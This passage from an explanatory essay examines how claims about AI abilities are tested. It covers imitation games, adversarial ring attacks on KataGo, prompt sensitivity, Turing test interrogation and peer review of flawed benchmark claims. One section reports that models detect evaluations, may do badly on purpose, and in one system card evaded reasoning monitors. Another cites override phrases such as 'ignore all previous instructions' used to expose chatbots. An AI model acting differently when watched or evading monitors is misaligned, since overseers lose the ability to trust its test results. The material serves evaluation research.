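Mitropolsky and colleagues also define a much stronger version, which has no distinguisher. It compares the probabilities with which A and B would give each possible reply, and requires the total difference to be at most ε after any earlier conversation. Someone would need to show this to say that A behaves like B on every possible input. One mathematical advantage of this definition is that if A imitates B within one margin and B imitates C within another, A imitates C within the sum of the two. But nobody can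 test it, because there are infinitely many possible conversations, and A and B might differ only in one that nobody has tried. The ordinary version considers only the conversations that the distinguisher chooses to start.

The main advantage of a distinguisher is that it can ask directly about a difference that random questions would almost never find. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a system B whose copies all hold the same password. By asking for the password, a copy of B can identify any imitator with one question, even an imitator that behaves exactly like B in every other respect. This is an extreme case of a failure confined to rare inputs. The distinguisher also adapts its questions to the answers and makes them up during the game, so there is no fixed list that could leak into training data.

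The team tried the test in 2,160 games among nine language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The models' overall scores ranked them in roughly the same order as three public leaderboards, although the games used no benchmark questions. The distinguishers also tested their partners harder than people usually do. About 63% of the games that the team analysed included a question on mathematics, science, facts or similar topics, and 89% included questions about identity or style.

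The drawback is that a pass now depends on the distinguisher. Ministral 8B, the lowest-scoring model, accepted another model as a copy of itself in 23 of 25 games, so passing against it shows very little. GPT-5.4 made the opposite error and rejected nearly every partner. It caught Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36 of 38 games, but it also rejected genuine copies of itself in 32 of 39. Its accuracy over both kinds of game was therefore only about 56%, and Gemini would pass with a margin of 0.1.

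The result can depend on which questions the judge asks. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could ask anything, it detected Gemini's imitation in 22 of 40 games and recognised its own copies in 39 of 40, an accuracy of 76%. The researchers then told it not to ask about identity or rely on surface style, and to include a question that tested ability. It detected Gemini in only one of 25 games and accepted all 25 of its own copies, so its accuracy fell to 52%. Telling it to choose difficult questions as well raised its accuracy to only 60%. With a margin of 0.1, the same imitator fails when Claude may ask anything and, in this small sample, passes when Claude follows either set of instructions.

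The number of questions matters too. In a smaller experiment, Claude detected Gemini 40% of the time with one turn and 90% of the time with three or more. Extra turns did not improve Ministral's results against Gemini, presumably because it could not generate useful questions.

One could try to avoid depending on a single distinguisher by using several. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe a version in which any third system can be the distinguisher, and they tried four models in that role. Claude and Gemini separated the other models clearly, while the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B could not rank them once the margin was above zero. A pass against several strong distinguishers is better evidence than a pass against one. But requiring A to pass against every possible distinguisher would bring back the untestable version, because for any conversation in which A and B differ, some possible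 distinguisher would start it.

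## Failures that the usual questions do not reveal

The machine with a rare fault that a thousand human conversations did not reveal was an invented example, but researchers have found a similar fault in real programs that play the board game Go. By 2022 the best Go programs were far stronger than any human player, but a strategy that loses to novices could beat them nearly every time.

### Beating the best Go program with bad Go

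In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches ahead from the promising ones. Programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of future positions examined before each move.

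Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player, so it gave KataGo only valid inputs.

The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Because this trick arguably exploits a technicality in the scoring, Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a rule against passing early. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and they trained a new one against the repaired program.

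The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

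People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned it from the adversary's game records. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. He also beat a KataGo program that started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against four more Go programs.

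David Wu, who created KataGo, and others independently confirmed the weakness, which was easy because the program, the attack code and many game records were public. KataGo had been available since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the three years before a deliberate search found it.

Wu gives a partial explanation in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones normally survives if it encloses two secure empty points, called eyes. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule works for most groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in KataGo's training games, so the network seems to apply patterns from ordinary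 groups to looped ones even when those patterns do not hold.

### Repairs that stopped only the last attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits per move. Repeating the original test would not have revealed that the fault remained. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

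Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences. The first was the extra training that KataGo's developers had introduced. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new Go program built on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, to test whether KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. That program also lost to ring attacks.

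The table gives results for the original KataGo and for the two defences that used extra training.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
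| December 2023, more such training | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more such training | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The version trained for nine rounds could beat all the attackers it had trained against but lost to new attackers that used slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues found that people see only subtle differences between these rings and can defend against all of them about equally well.

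In the "gift" attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change with the version of that rule. The rule almost never affects which move is best, so the network received little training signal about when it does.

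The defences did make attacks harder. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that one attacker beat the nine-round version in 91.5% of games at 512 visits but in only 5% at 4,096. More search therefore helps against some attacks, but it did not stop the strongest ones.

A later design looks more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined KataGo's type of network with transformer layers, which can relate distant parts of the board. This cut the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24% on 24 games that Wang's team had recorded. However, those games came from an attacker trained against KataGo. The nine-round version had also done well against old attackers, so the new design still needs a test against an attacker trained to beat it.

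In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can differ in size, eyes and surrounding groups, and some combinations will still cause errors.

### The same problem with different numbers

A tester who does not know where a system fails can take a question the system answers correctly and change a detail that should not matter. If the answer becomes wrong, the system probably relied on that detail. Changing one thing at a time also helps locate the fault. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of Go positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and open in the other. The activity in KataGo's network was similar for both positions up to a certain layer, where a few components began to respond very differently.

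For language models, the best-known studies of this kind used GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned some of the problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Every model they tested did worse when the numbers changed, though the strongest lost very little. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more, in some cases by up to 65%. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the added remark says that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.

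Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K. Several families of models did clearly worse on these than on the originals, probably in part because of contamination. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. So even in 2024, poor results on new arithmetic problems were a fault of particular models, not of language models in general. Developers have since released much stronger models, to which the old figures should not be applied.

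An altered question can be unfair. People expect a story problem to mention things for a reason, so a careful reader might wonder whether the small kiwis should count. New numbers can also make a sum harder. The best check is to give both versions to people. If their scores fall as much as the model's, the alteration probably made the question harder or less clear.

Small drops can also be due to chance. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 original questions correctly and 90 of the altered ones. Only the questions on which the two results differ are informative. If b questions went from right to wrong, c went from wrong to right, and there are n pairs, the standard error of the drop is

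√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

With b = 8 and c = 3, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point drop runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 11, so the model may not depend on the original numbers at all. Testers can narrow the interval by writing several altered versions of each question.

### Changes to the wording of a prompt

A model's accuracy can depend as much on the formatting of a question as on its content. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between parts of a prompt. On one task, the accuracy of a small version of Meta's Llama 2, now an old model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats that a person would consider equivalent.

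More recent results are steadier when instructions are reworded, at least for comparisons between models. In Mitropolsky and colleagues' 2026 imitation games between language models, paraphrasing the instructions left the relationships between the models broadly stable, with some changes for particular models. Wording may still matter, because two models can keep their order while both their scores change. The persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the Turing test changed much more than the wording, since it told the model what sort of person to imitate.

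Sensitivity to the prompt counts against some claims about a system but not others. If a model solves a set of problems with one prompt out of ten, that is enough to show that it can solve them. Someone who types the question in their own words may still get a wrong answer, so a claim about ordinary use needs results from many prompts, preferably written by different people. The average score over those prompts estimates what a typical user would get, and the lowest shows how poor the results can be.

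### Which questions expose a machine

Interrogators in a Turing test can ask whatever they like, but they tend to ask similar things. Jones and Bergen sorted their five-minute games by the approaches that interrogators used, and a game could count under more than one. Small talk was the most common approach. Interrogators asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50% of games, and asked whether the witness was human in 19%.

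Interrogators were most often right when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried to override a model's instructions with a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions", but they seldom did either. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches, perhaps because language models are trained on a great deal of text about both.

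A rare but effective question hardly affects the overall result. Suppose interrogators try to override the instructions in 5% of games and are right in 85% of those, but are right in only 45% of the rest. Their overall accuracy is

0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.47,

so the machine passes, although anyone who knew the right question could usually expose it.

Jones and Bergen's comparison does not prove that strange questions caused the better verdicts. Interrogators chose their own questions, and those who thought of strange ones may have been better judges anyway. A future test could settle this by telling a randomly chosen half of the interrogators to ask strange questions.

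The most common reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts concerned language style, such as a typing error, and made up 27% of the total. Interrogators were more often right when they relied on how a witness handled questions or on what it did not know. One wrote that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". To pass, a machine must therefore hide some of its knowledge, which is an odd requirement for an intelligence test.

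Language style often misled the Finnish interrogators, but they also used better clues. Segersven and Henttonen scored each kind of clue by subtracting the number of wrong judgements from the number of right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided judgements. Guessing would produce a score of zero.

| Basis of the judgement | Number of judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language style | 58 | −0.35 |
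| Memories, feelings, tastes and routines | 73 | +0.14 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | +0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half of the participants began with language style, the least reliable clue. Segersven and Henttonen illustrate the mistake with an exchange in which an interrogator asked the witnesses what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves, and judged one answer to be human because it had a missing comma and a colloquial word.

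Questions based on what language models can and cannot do had the highest score, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only 24 judgements. The result is marked as significant in the paper's table but described as only a trend in the text, with a p-value of 0.059. There is much stronger evidence that relying on style does harm.

### When a model can recognise the test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The test then samples the model's behaviour only on inputs that look like a test. The same question, even in ordinary wording, may produce different behaviour depending on whether the surrounding text resembles an examination or a real request.

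Suppose a model makes up facts in 5% of ordinary conversations but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of test conversations, testers will measure a failure rate of

0.10 × 5% = 0.5%,

a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra describes more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Together, these findings make testing harder, because testers often look in a model's reasoning for signs that it has detected a test.

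A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less if the claim is only about what the model can do. Jones and Bergen's shorter prompt told the models that they were about to take part in a Turing test, and the human witnesses knew it too. A pass under those conditions is still evidence that a model can imitate a person, but it is weak evidence about how often the model would claim to be human in ordinary use. Awareness also makes failures harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose.

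Testers can reduce the problem by using inputs from real conversations, with the users' permission. They can also mix test inputs with ordinary ones and ask the model to sort them. If the model sorts them as well as it can and still does no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to explain its results.

### Average-case and worst-case claims

Pelrine's wins refute the claim that no human can beat a program like KataGo on even terms, but they are consistent with KataGo usually playing better than people. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played an official match against KataGo in 2026, he received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the chances roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

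These are an average-case claim and a worst-case claim. Let p(x) be the probability that input x comes up, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it. Then

average failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x), and worst-case failure rate = max f(x).

A failure with a tiny p(x) hardly changes the average but can determine the worst case. In Go, x is an opponent's whole strategy, and before 2022 the probability of an opponent using the ring attack was close to zero.

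To support an average-case claim, testers have to say which people or questions p(x) describes and draw a random sample from them. A few failures do not refute such a claim, but a change in the population can make it false. If one opponent in 100 learns the ring attack and wins 90% of the time, KataGo's loss rate rises by almost one percentage point. If half of them learn it, KataGo loses nearly half its games, although the program has not changed. Likewise, a machine that passes with today's interrogators may fail once a newspaper prints a question that exposes it.

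One confirmed failure refutes a claim that a system never fails. For weaker worst-case claims, a successful attack shows that the system's worst case is at least as bad as the attack's result. An opponent who alternates colours with a perfect Go player can win at most half the games. One adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, at least 47 percentage points more than it could win against a perfect player. An unsuccessful search for attacks does not show how bad the worst case could be, because a better attacker might exist.

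People fail on strange inputs too, which is a good reason not to demand perfection from a machine. Wu says that loops can fool human Go players at first, and professionals who have studied all their lives still misjudge some complicated fights. But Go allows a direct comparison between people and machines. Wang and colleagues put their adversary on a public server for a month, and even novices could beat it. People also tend to understand the trick after a brief explanation, whereas KataGo needed many examples and still made mistakes with new loops.

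Tseng and colleagues use this comparison in one of their definitions of robustness, which requires that nobody can make a program lose through a blunder that a human would not make. Another definition measures robustness by the computing power needed to train an attacker that wins. Both are easier to test than a claim about every possible input. A developer could claim, for example, that no attacker trained with less than a tenth of the program's computing budget wins more than 5% of games. That claim would have been false for the nine-round version, because the attacker that won 81% of games against it used less than a twentieth of its budget.

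Evidence for a worst-case claim therefore has to include who searched for failures, what access they had, how long they spent and what they tried. Access can greatly affect what a search finds. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on a model that predicts sequences of game moves. In one, the attacker always chooses the legal move after which the model is most likely to reply illegally. This requires the model's probabilities for its possible replies, which an ordinary user does not see. The study also includes two opponents that do not look for faults, so that readers can compare their results with those of the attacks.

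Testers can also calibrate the people who search for faults by giving them a program with a known fault, such as the 2022 version of KataGo, which is vulnerable to the ring attack. If a team that had never heard of the attack spent a month on that version and found nothing, its failure to find a weakness in a newer program would be weak evidence that none exists.

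## What peer review can check in such a claim

Reviewers can rarely search for a machine's weaknesses, because journals usually send them a written report and not the machine. Some teams also supply the conversations, the scores or the code. Reviewers can establish more when they have more of this material.

| Question | What a reviewer needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| Was the sample large enough, and does the conclusion follow from the result? | The report |
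| Did the team fix the pass criterion in advance? | A dated plan |
| Did the team count the verdicts correctly? | The score sheets or data |
| Did the interrogators ask hard questions? | All the transcripts |
| Are the transcripts complete, and did the named model write the replies? | A trustworthy witness, or access to the system and its logs |
| Did the team run other tests and leave them out? | A full list of the tests it planned and ran |

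Reviewers are well placed to answer the question about sample size and conclusions. Anyone who read the 2014 press release could have worked out that ten interrogators out of 30 are too few to tell a win rate of 25% from one of 35%. Leaving out other tests is much harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot's true win rate is 25%, so that it reaches ten out of 30 in about one event in five. If its makers hold five events and report only the best, the chance that they have a success to report is

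1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

Their report could be accurate in every detail, and a reviewer would have no reason to suspect the other four events. (The Reading organisers did report their earlier, less successful events.)

### Why a transcript convinces only the questioner

Another weakness of Turing tests is that, unlike most written evidence, they convince only the person who asks the questions. Shieber, who compared the Turing test to an interactive proof, notes that both are nontransferable in this sense.

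Suppose a prover has to say which of two networks you have relabelled. The record of a successful round contains the relabelled network and the right answer. You could write that record without a prover, because you already know the answer. Twenty correct answers in a row are excellent evidence for you, because you know that you chose at random and kept your choices secret. A stranger who reads the record does not know this, so they learn nothing about the prover.

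One person can write both sides of a sensible conversation, so a transcript doesn't prove that a machine took part. Even if the machine wrote its own replies, the interrogator may have kept to subjects that its programmers had prepared. Computer scientists call this a "cooked demo". Somebody watching the interrogator would be little better off than a reader of the transcript, because the watcher doesn't know how the interrogator chose the questions. Shieber says that many researchers in his field have learned to distrust published transcripts for this reason, and that you can be sure only if you ask the questions yourself.

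A transcript can mislead even when nobody has staged anything. Shieber gives a six-line program that could pass two Turing tests held at the same time. It relays messages between the two interrogators, so each has a sensible conversation with a person. Both transcripts are genuine, but the program cannot converse at all. To detect the trick, a reviewer would need to see both transcripts, which contain the same sentences. This is a good reason for a team to publish every conversation from an event, with timestamps.

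An anonymous reviewer of Shieber's paper objected that the same problem affects all of science, since a paper's readers were not in the laboratory and its results could be invented. Shieber agreed, and answered that people trust scholarly publishing because of its record, in which incorrect results fail to replicate, faked ones occasionally come to light, and both seem to be rare. This is a good answer for fields where people often repeat experiments, but it is less reassuring for claims that a machine has passed an intelligence test, because other teams have repeated few of them.

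A reader should also worry less about fakery when somebody would have had to fake more. A single impressive conversation is easy to stage, but Jones and Bergen's 1,023 games would be much harder because 284 people took part and could have complained.

### A proof that anyone can recheck

A mathematical proof does not have this weakness. Scott Aaronson, in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. He said both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anyone can run the checker without trusting the company, the model or earlier readers. Experts still have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement express the intended theorem, but they can also do that from the file.

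The Lean check establishes the theorem but not how anyone found the proof. The file does not record how many attempts failed, how much people helped or which model did the work. A mathematician who only wants to know whether VP ≠ VNP does not need these details, but they matter for the claim that a certain model can solve open problems without help. A reader of the Lean file has to take them on trust, much as a reader of a transcript does.

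The Lean file is still better evidence of ability than a transcript. Any competent writer can invent a sensible conversation, but a valid proof of an open problem can exist only if some person or machine found it, even if it remains unclear which one deserves the credit.

### Checking what a score means

Reviewers can often check whether a score supports the words used to describe it, even without access to the system. Warwick and Shah submitted their report on the 2014 event to a journal in November 2014, and the journal accepted it in April 2015, almost eleven months after the press release. The report explains how the organisers counted the verdicts, which the press release had not done. Interrogators could mark each witness as human, machine or unsure, and the score depends on what counts as a mistake.

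| What counts as a mistake | Interrogators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marking Goostman as human | At most 7 of 30 | 23% |
| Marking Goostman as human, or being unsure about it | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| Being wrong or unsure about either witness | 13 of 30 | 43% |

Warwick and Shah give figures of 33% and 43%, and prefer 33% as the stricter. Their comments on the individual conversations imply a figure of 23%, below the 30% mark, because at least three of the ten interrogators were unsure about Goostman.

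The organisers' rule is defensible, because Turing's forecast was about how often interrogators make "the right identification", and an unsure interrogator has not made one. But the press release said Goostman had convinced 33% of the interrogators that it was human, and the unsure ones were not convinced. A reviewer could have asked for all three figures and for evidence that the organisers chose the rule before the event.

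The report prints only the ten pairs of conversations in which Goostman escaped identification. Warwick and Shah attribute its success partly to asking questions and taking control of the conversation, and they say that it often did worse in other transcripts, where the interrogator dominated. Readers can't check this explanation without the transcripts of the 20 games Goostman lost, because it may have asked just as many questions in those.

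The printed transcripts show how lightly some interrogators tested the chatbot Goostman. One asked it six questions, mostly about details like its height, weight and age, and it answered only three directly. Some verdicts also look unreliable. Another interrogator correctly identified Goostman as a machine but scored its conversation 100 out of 100 for being humanlike.

The report's claims remained inconsistent after peer review. The abstract calls Goostman the first machine to pass the Turing test, while the conclusion says only that it was the first to exceed 30% in the team's own studies. The evidence supports the conclusion's claim much better than the abstract's.

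When a claim rests on an exam score, reviewers often need to ask whom the machine is being compared with. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which lawyers in most US states must pass. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, traced this percentile to figures from exams held in February. Many February test takers have already failed the exam in July, and they score lower than test takers in general.

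A score's percentile can depend heavily on the comparison group. Suppose, using invented figures, that February scores average 260 with a standard deviation of 30. The 298 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 would then be 1.27 standard deviations above average and higher than about 90% of February scores. If July scores average 280 with the same standard deviation, 298 would be higher than only about 73% of them.

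Martínez estimated GPT-4's real position from several sets of data:

| Comparison group | GPT-4's estimated percentile |
|---|---|
| People who took the exam in July | Below the 69th |
| People taking it for the first time | About the 62nd |
| People who passed | About the 48th |
| People who passed, essays only | About the 15th |

Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice questions but questioned the marking of the essays. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, the original claim set off a flurry of media hype. Before the launch, a reviewer could have questioned GPT-4's percentile without running the model, by asking who the other test takers were. That percentile is now only of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, but a reviewer can ask the same question about any percentile.

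### A perfect score at MIT

Sometimes a paper's description of its method is enough to undermine its headline. In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in a preprint, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, that GPT-4 "achieves a perfect solve rate" on questions from MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. Their dataset contained 4,550 question parts, but the perfect score was for a test set of 288. News reports blurred the difference. Analytics India Magazine, for example, described the claim as a score of 100% with a dataset of 4,550 questions.

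The preprint describes how GPT-4 reached 100%:

1. GPT-4 answered each question without any examples.
2. GPT-4 also graded the answers from 0 to 5, using the correct solutions.
3. For each question that had not received full marks, GPT-4 tried again after seeing the three most similar questions in the dataset, with their solutions.
4. It tried the remaining questions again with instructions to reason step by step, then by criticising its own answers, and then in the role of various experts.

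The procedure used the answer key to decide when GPT-4 could stop. A perfect score obtained this way is not equivalent to full marks in an ordinary exam, where students can't retry a question until they are told their answer is right. Grading errors also had unequal effects. If the grader rejected a correct answer, GPT-4 got another try, but if the grader accepted a wrong answer, the question counted as solved. Suppose GPT-4 cannot solve a question and the grader wrongly gives full marks to one in five bad answers. Over five independent attempts, the chance that the question counts as solved is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

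There is also a mathematical gap between the procedure and the stated aim. Zhang and colleagues say that they want to find the prompt W that gives the highest average grade over the whole dataset. Their procedure instead keeps the best result for each question Q, whichever prompt produced it. If g(W, Q) is the grade, then

average over Q of [max over W of g(W, Q)] ≥ max over W of [average over Q of g(W, Q)].

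The two sides can differ greatly. If GPT-4 solves half the questions with one prompt and the other half with another, the left side is 100%, but neither prompt scores more than 50%. Someone using GPT-4 on a new question doesn't know the answer yet, so they can't use it to choose the prompt.

The examples were another problem. The dataset splits 1,679 questions into 4,550 parts, about 2.7 per question, and each part begins with the set-up of the whole question. The items most similar to a given part will therefore often be other parts of the same question, whose solutions may contain the answer.

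Even the preprint's overall success rate for the older model GPT-3.5 does not match the rows of its own tables. One table breaks the rate down by type of task and another by type of answer, and both give 36% overall. Weighted by the number of parts, however, the rows of the first table average about 40% and those of the second about 32%. Leaving out the three courses that had no solutions hardly changes either figure. The team may have averaged the results in some way that the preprint does not explain, and a referee who checked the arithmetic would have asked about it.

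Other faults were visible only in the data. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they would not make the dataset public, to keep it out of training data, but three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, were able to inspect the test questions. Their paper, *What follows is a critical analysis*, describes much of the test set as contaminated and compares GPT-4 to a student who was given the answers just before the test. They also found incomplete questions that nobody could have answered from the text. These questions are the most damaging evidence, because a perfect score on them means that the answers had leaked or the grading was wrong.

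The students then reran the first step, in which GPT-4 saw no examples, and people graded the answers. Of the 96 answers graded by the time of the students' update, about 58% were correct, 32% were wrong, and the rest were either mostly correct or responses to invalid questions. This does not show what the full procedure would have scored with honest grading, so the case against the 100% score depends on the retries, the leaked answers and the impossible questions.

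### Between preprint and journal

Readers seldom learn what changes referees asked for, but they can in the case of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek released a preprint and the model's weights in January 2025, and Nature published the paper that September with the reports of eight referees and DeepSeek's replies.

The referees asked whether the model's training data might have included benchmark questions. DeepSeek described how it had filtered the data, and it added results on tests that came out after the model's release. It also gave more detail about training and safety, and toned down language that described the model as if it were a person. These referees could have downloaded the model, which is unusual. But DeepSeek had not released the training data, so they had to take its account of the filtering largely on trust. The results on later tests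 were better evidence, because those questions did not exist when the model was trained.

Jones and Bergen's study also changed between preprint and journal. The March 2025 preprint was titled *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The title of the version published in PNAS on 19 May 2026 includes the more precise phrase "a standard three-party Turing test", which the preprint's abstract had already used.

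The more important change was the new experiment with 15-minute games, which addressed the objection that five minutes is too short. In the five-minute games, interrogators had been more accurate against Llama 3.1 in longer conversations, which suggested that more time might help them. In the new experiment, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Jones and Bergen do not say whether referees asked for this experiment, and they may have planned it themselves.

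OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time the paper appeared in PNAS, so readers could no longer test the model that got the best results.

Peer review also left some small errors in the PNAS paper. In the student group, Llama 3.1 with the persona prompt won 49 of 108 games. The z-score measures how many standard errors this is from the 50% expected by chance:

z = (49/108 − 0.5) / √(0.25/108) ≈ −0.96.

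If the true rate were 50%, a result at least this low would occur about 17% of the time. The paper gives the right z-score but puts this probability at 8%. When it tests whether the same 49 wins are significantly above chance, it gives a z-score of −0.193. The paper also reports 445 games with students, but the results in its table add up to 447.

These errors don't change the conclusions, and the correct probability of 17% is even further from statistical significance than the printed one. But they suggest that nobody recalculated the figures before publication. Readers should not assume that referees have checked the arithmetic, even in a leading journal.

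### Registered plans and open transcripts

A preregistration lets a reviewer compare what a team planned with what it reported. This is especially useful in a Turing test, where the choice of pass criterion can decide the outcome, as the three ways of counting Goostman's verdicts show. Jones and Bergen registered separate plans for the student group, the online workers and the 15-minute games. They analysed the students' results before running the test with online workers, so without a dated plan a reader might have wondered whether they had changed the criterion in between.

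A register can also help reviewers detect unreported tests. If a team registered five events and published one, a reviewer can ask what happened to the other four. This works only if the team registers every event, and a team could still run a private trial first. Jones and Bergen tried out different prompts and models beforehand and reported doing so.

Preregistration does not make a criterion a good one, and a reviewer should still object if the registered test is too small.

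Open transcripts let other people study the games further. Jones and Bergen published all their conversations without the participants' names, and Hager and colleagues used 557 of the 1,023 pairs to build a benchmark for software that tries to tell people from machines. They left out short conversations, and this could have made the set unusually easy or difficult. In the published results, the original interrogators were right in 53% of all games and 54.6% of the selected ones, so the selection made little difference by this rough measure.

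The reuse also showed that the clues separating people from machines in these games go beyond vocabulary. A program given only how often witnesses used each word was right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. The trained program that reached 78% could also use word order and context.

Reusing transcripts does not solve the problem of nontransferability, because the software could be analysing a staged conversation. Cameron Jones co-wrote both studies, so the new one is not fully independent of the original. Warwick and Shah planned another kind of reuse, in which new judges would read conversations from 2014 without knowing the original verdicts. This could show whether the first interrogators were unusually easy to fool, but not how Goostman would have answered other questions.

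Developers can train later models on whatever a team publishes. Hager and colleagues made their conversations available but held back a detailed analysis of the judges' mistakes, so that developers would not tune their software to this benchmark. This is a reasonable compromise, though readers cannot check the analysis.

### Public critics and formal referees

The MIT case shows how quickly public criticism can work. Chowdhuri and colleagues found the preprint on 16 June 2023, doubted its method within an hour, and suspected the dataset within two. Chowdhuri announced their findings on Twitter the next day. By 24 June, three of the professors who had signed the preprint had issued a public statement. By comparison, Warwick and Shah's paper was with its journal for five months, and Martínez's correction of the bar exam percentile appeared a year after OpenAI's claim.

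This speed depended on conditions that critics cannot count on. The preprint described its method openly, and the students had access to the test questions and knew MIT's courses well. They noticed the preprint only because it had gone viral, with more than 500 retweets in a day. An equally flawed paper that attracts less attention may never be read so closely, whereas a journal normally finds at least two experts for every paper it sends out for review.

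Public critics can also make mistakes, and usually no editor checks their work before it appears. Chowdhuri and colleagues sensibly opened their own criticism to public review. They published their code and grades, let anyone comment on the grades, and warned that they had not yet double-checked them. Some of the graders were expert volunteers who had contacted them after the first post.

The students do not think that public criticism can replace peer review. They complain that researchers often post papers about language models and share them widely before they are properly reviewed. A referee would probably have stopped the claim of a perfect score, because the preprint describes the retries. But formal review does not guarantee this, since Warwick and Shah's referees allowed the abstract's claim about Goostman.

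The best argument for formal review is that an editor can refuse to publish a paper until it discloses details that critics can only ask for. Within days of the Reading announcement, critics had raised most of the objections a referee could have raised from the press release. But they could not have known that some of the ten interrogators had only been unsure, because the organisers had not said so.

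## Checks by parties other than the claimant

Referees and public critics mostly rely on what a team chooses to report. An independent evaluator, who has no stake in the result, can question the machine directly. Evaluators choose the questions themselves, so they avoid the main weakness of a transcript, which is that readers cannot tell how its questions were chosen. But the developer usually owns the machine and decides who may use it, and sometimes pays for the test.

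### Rerunning a test or devising a new one

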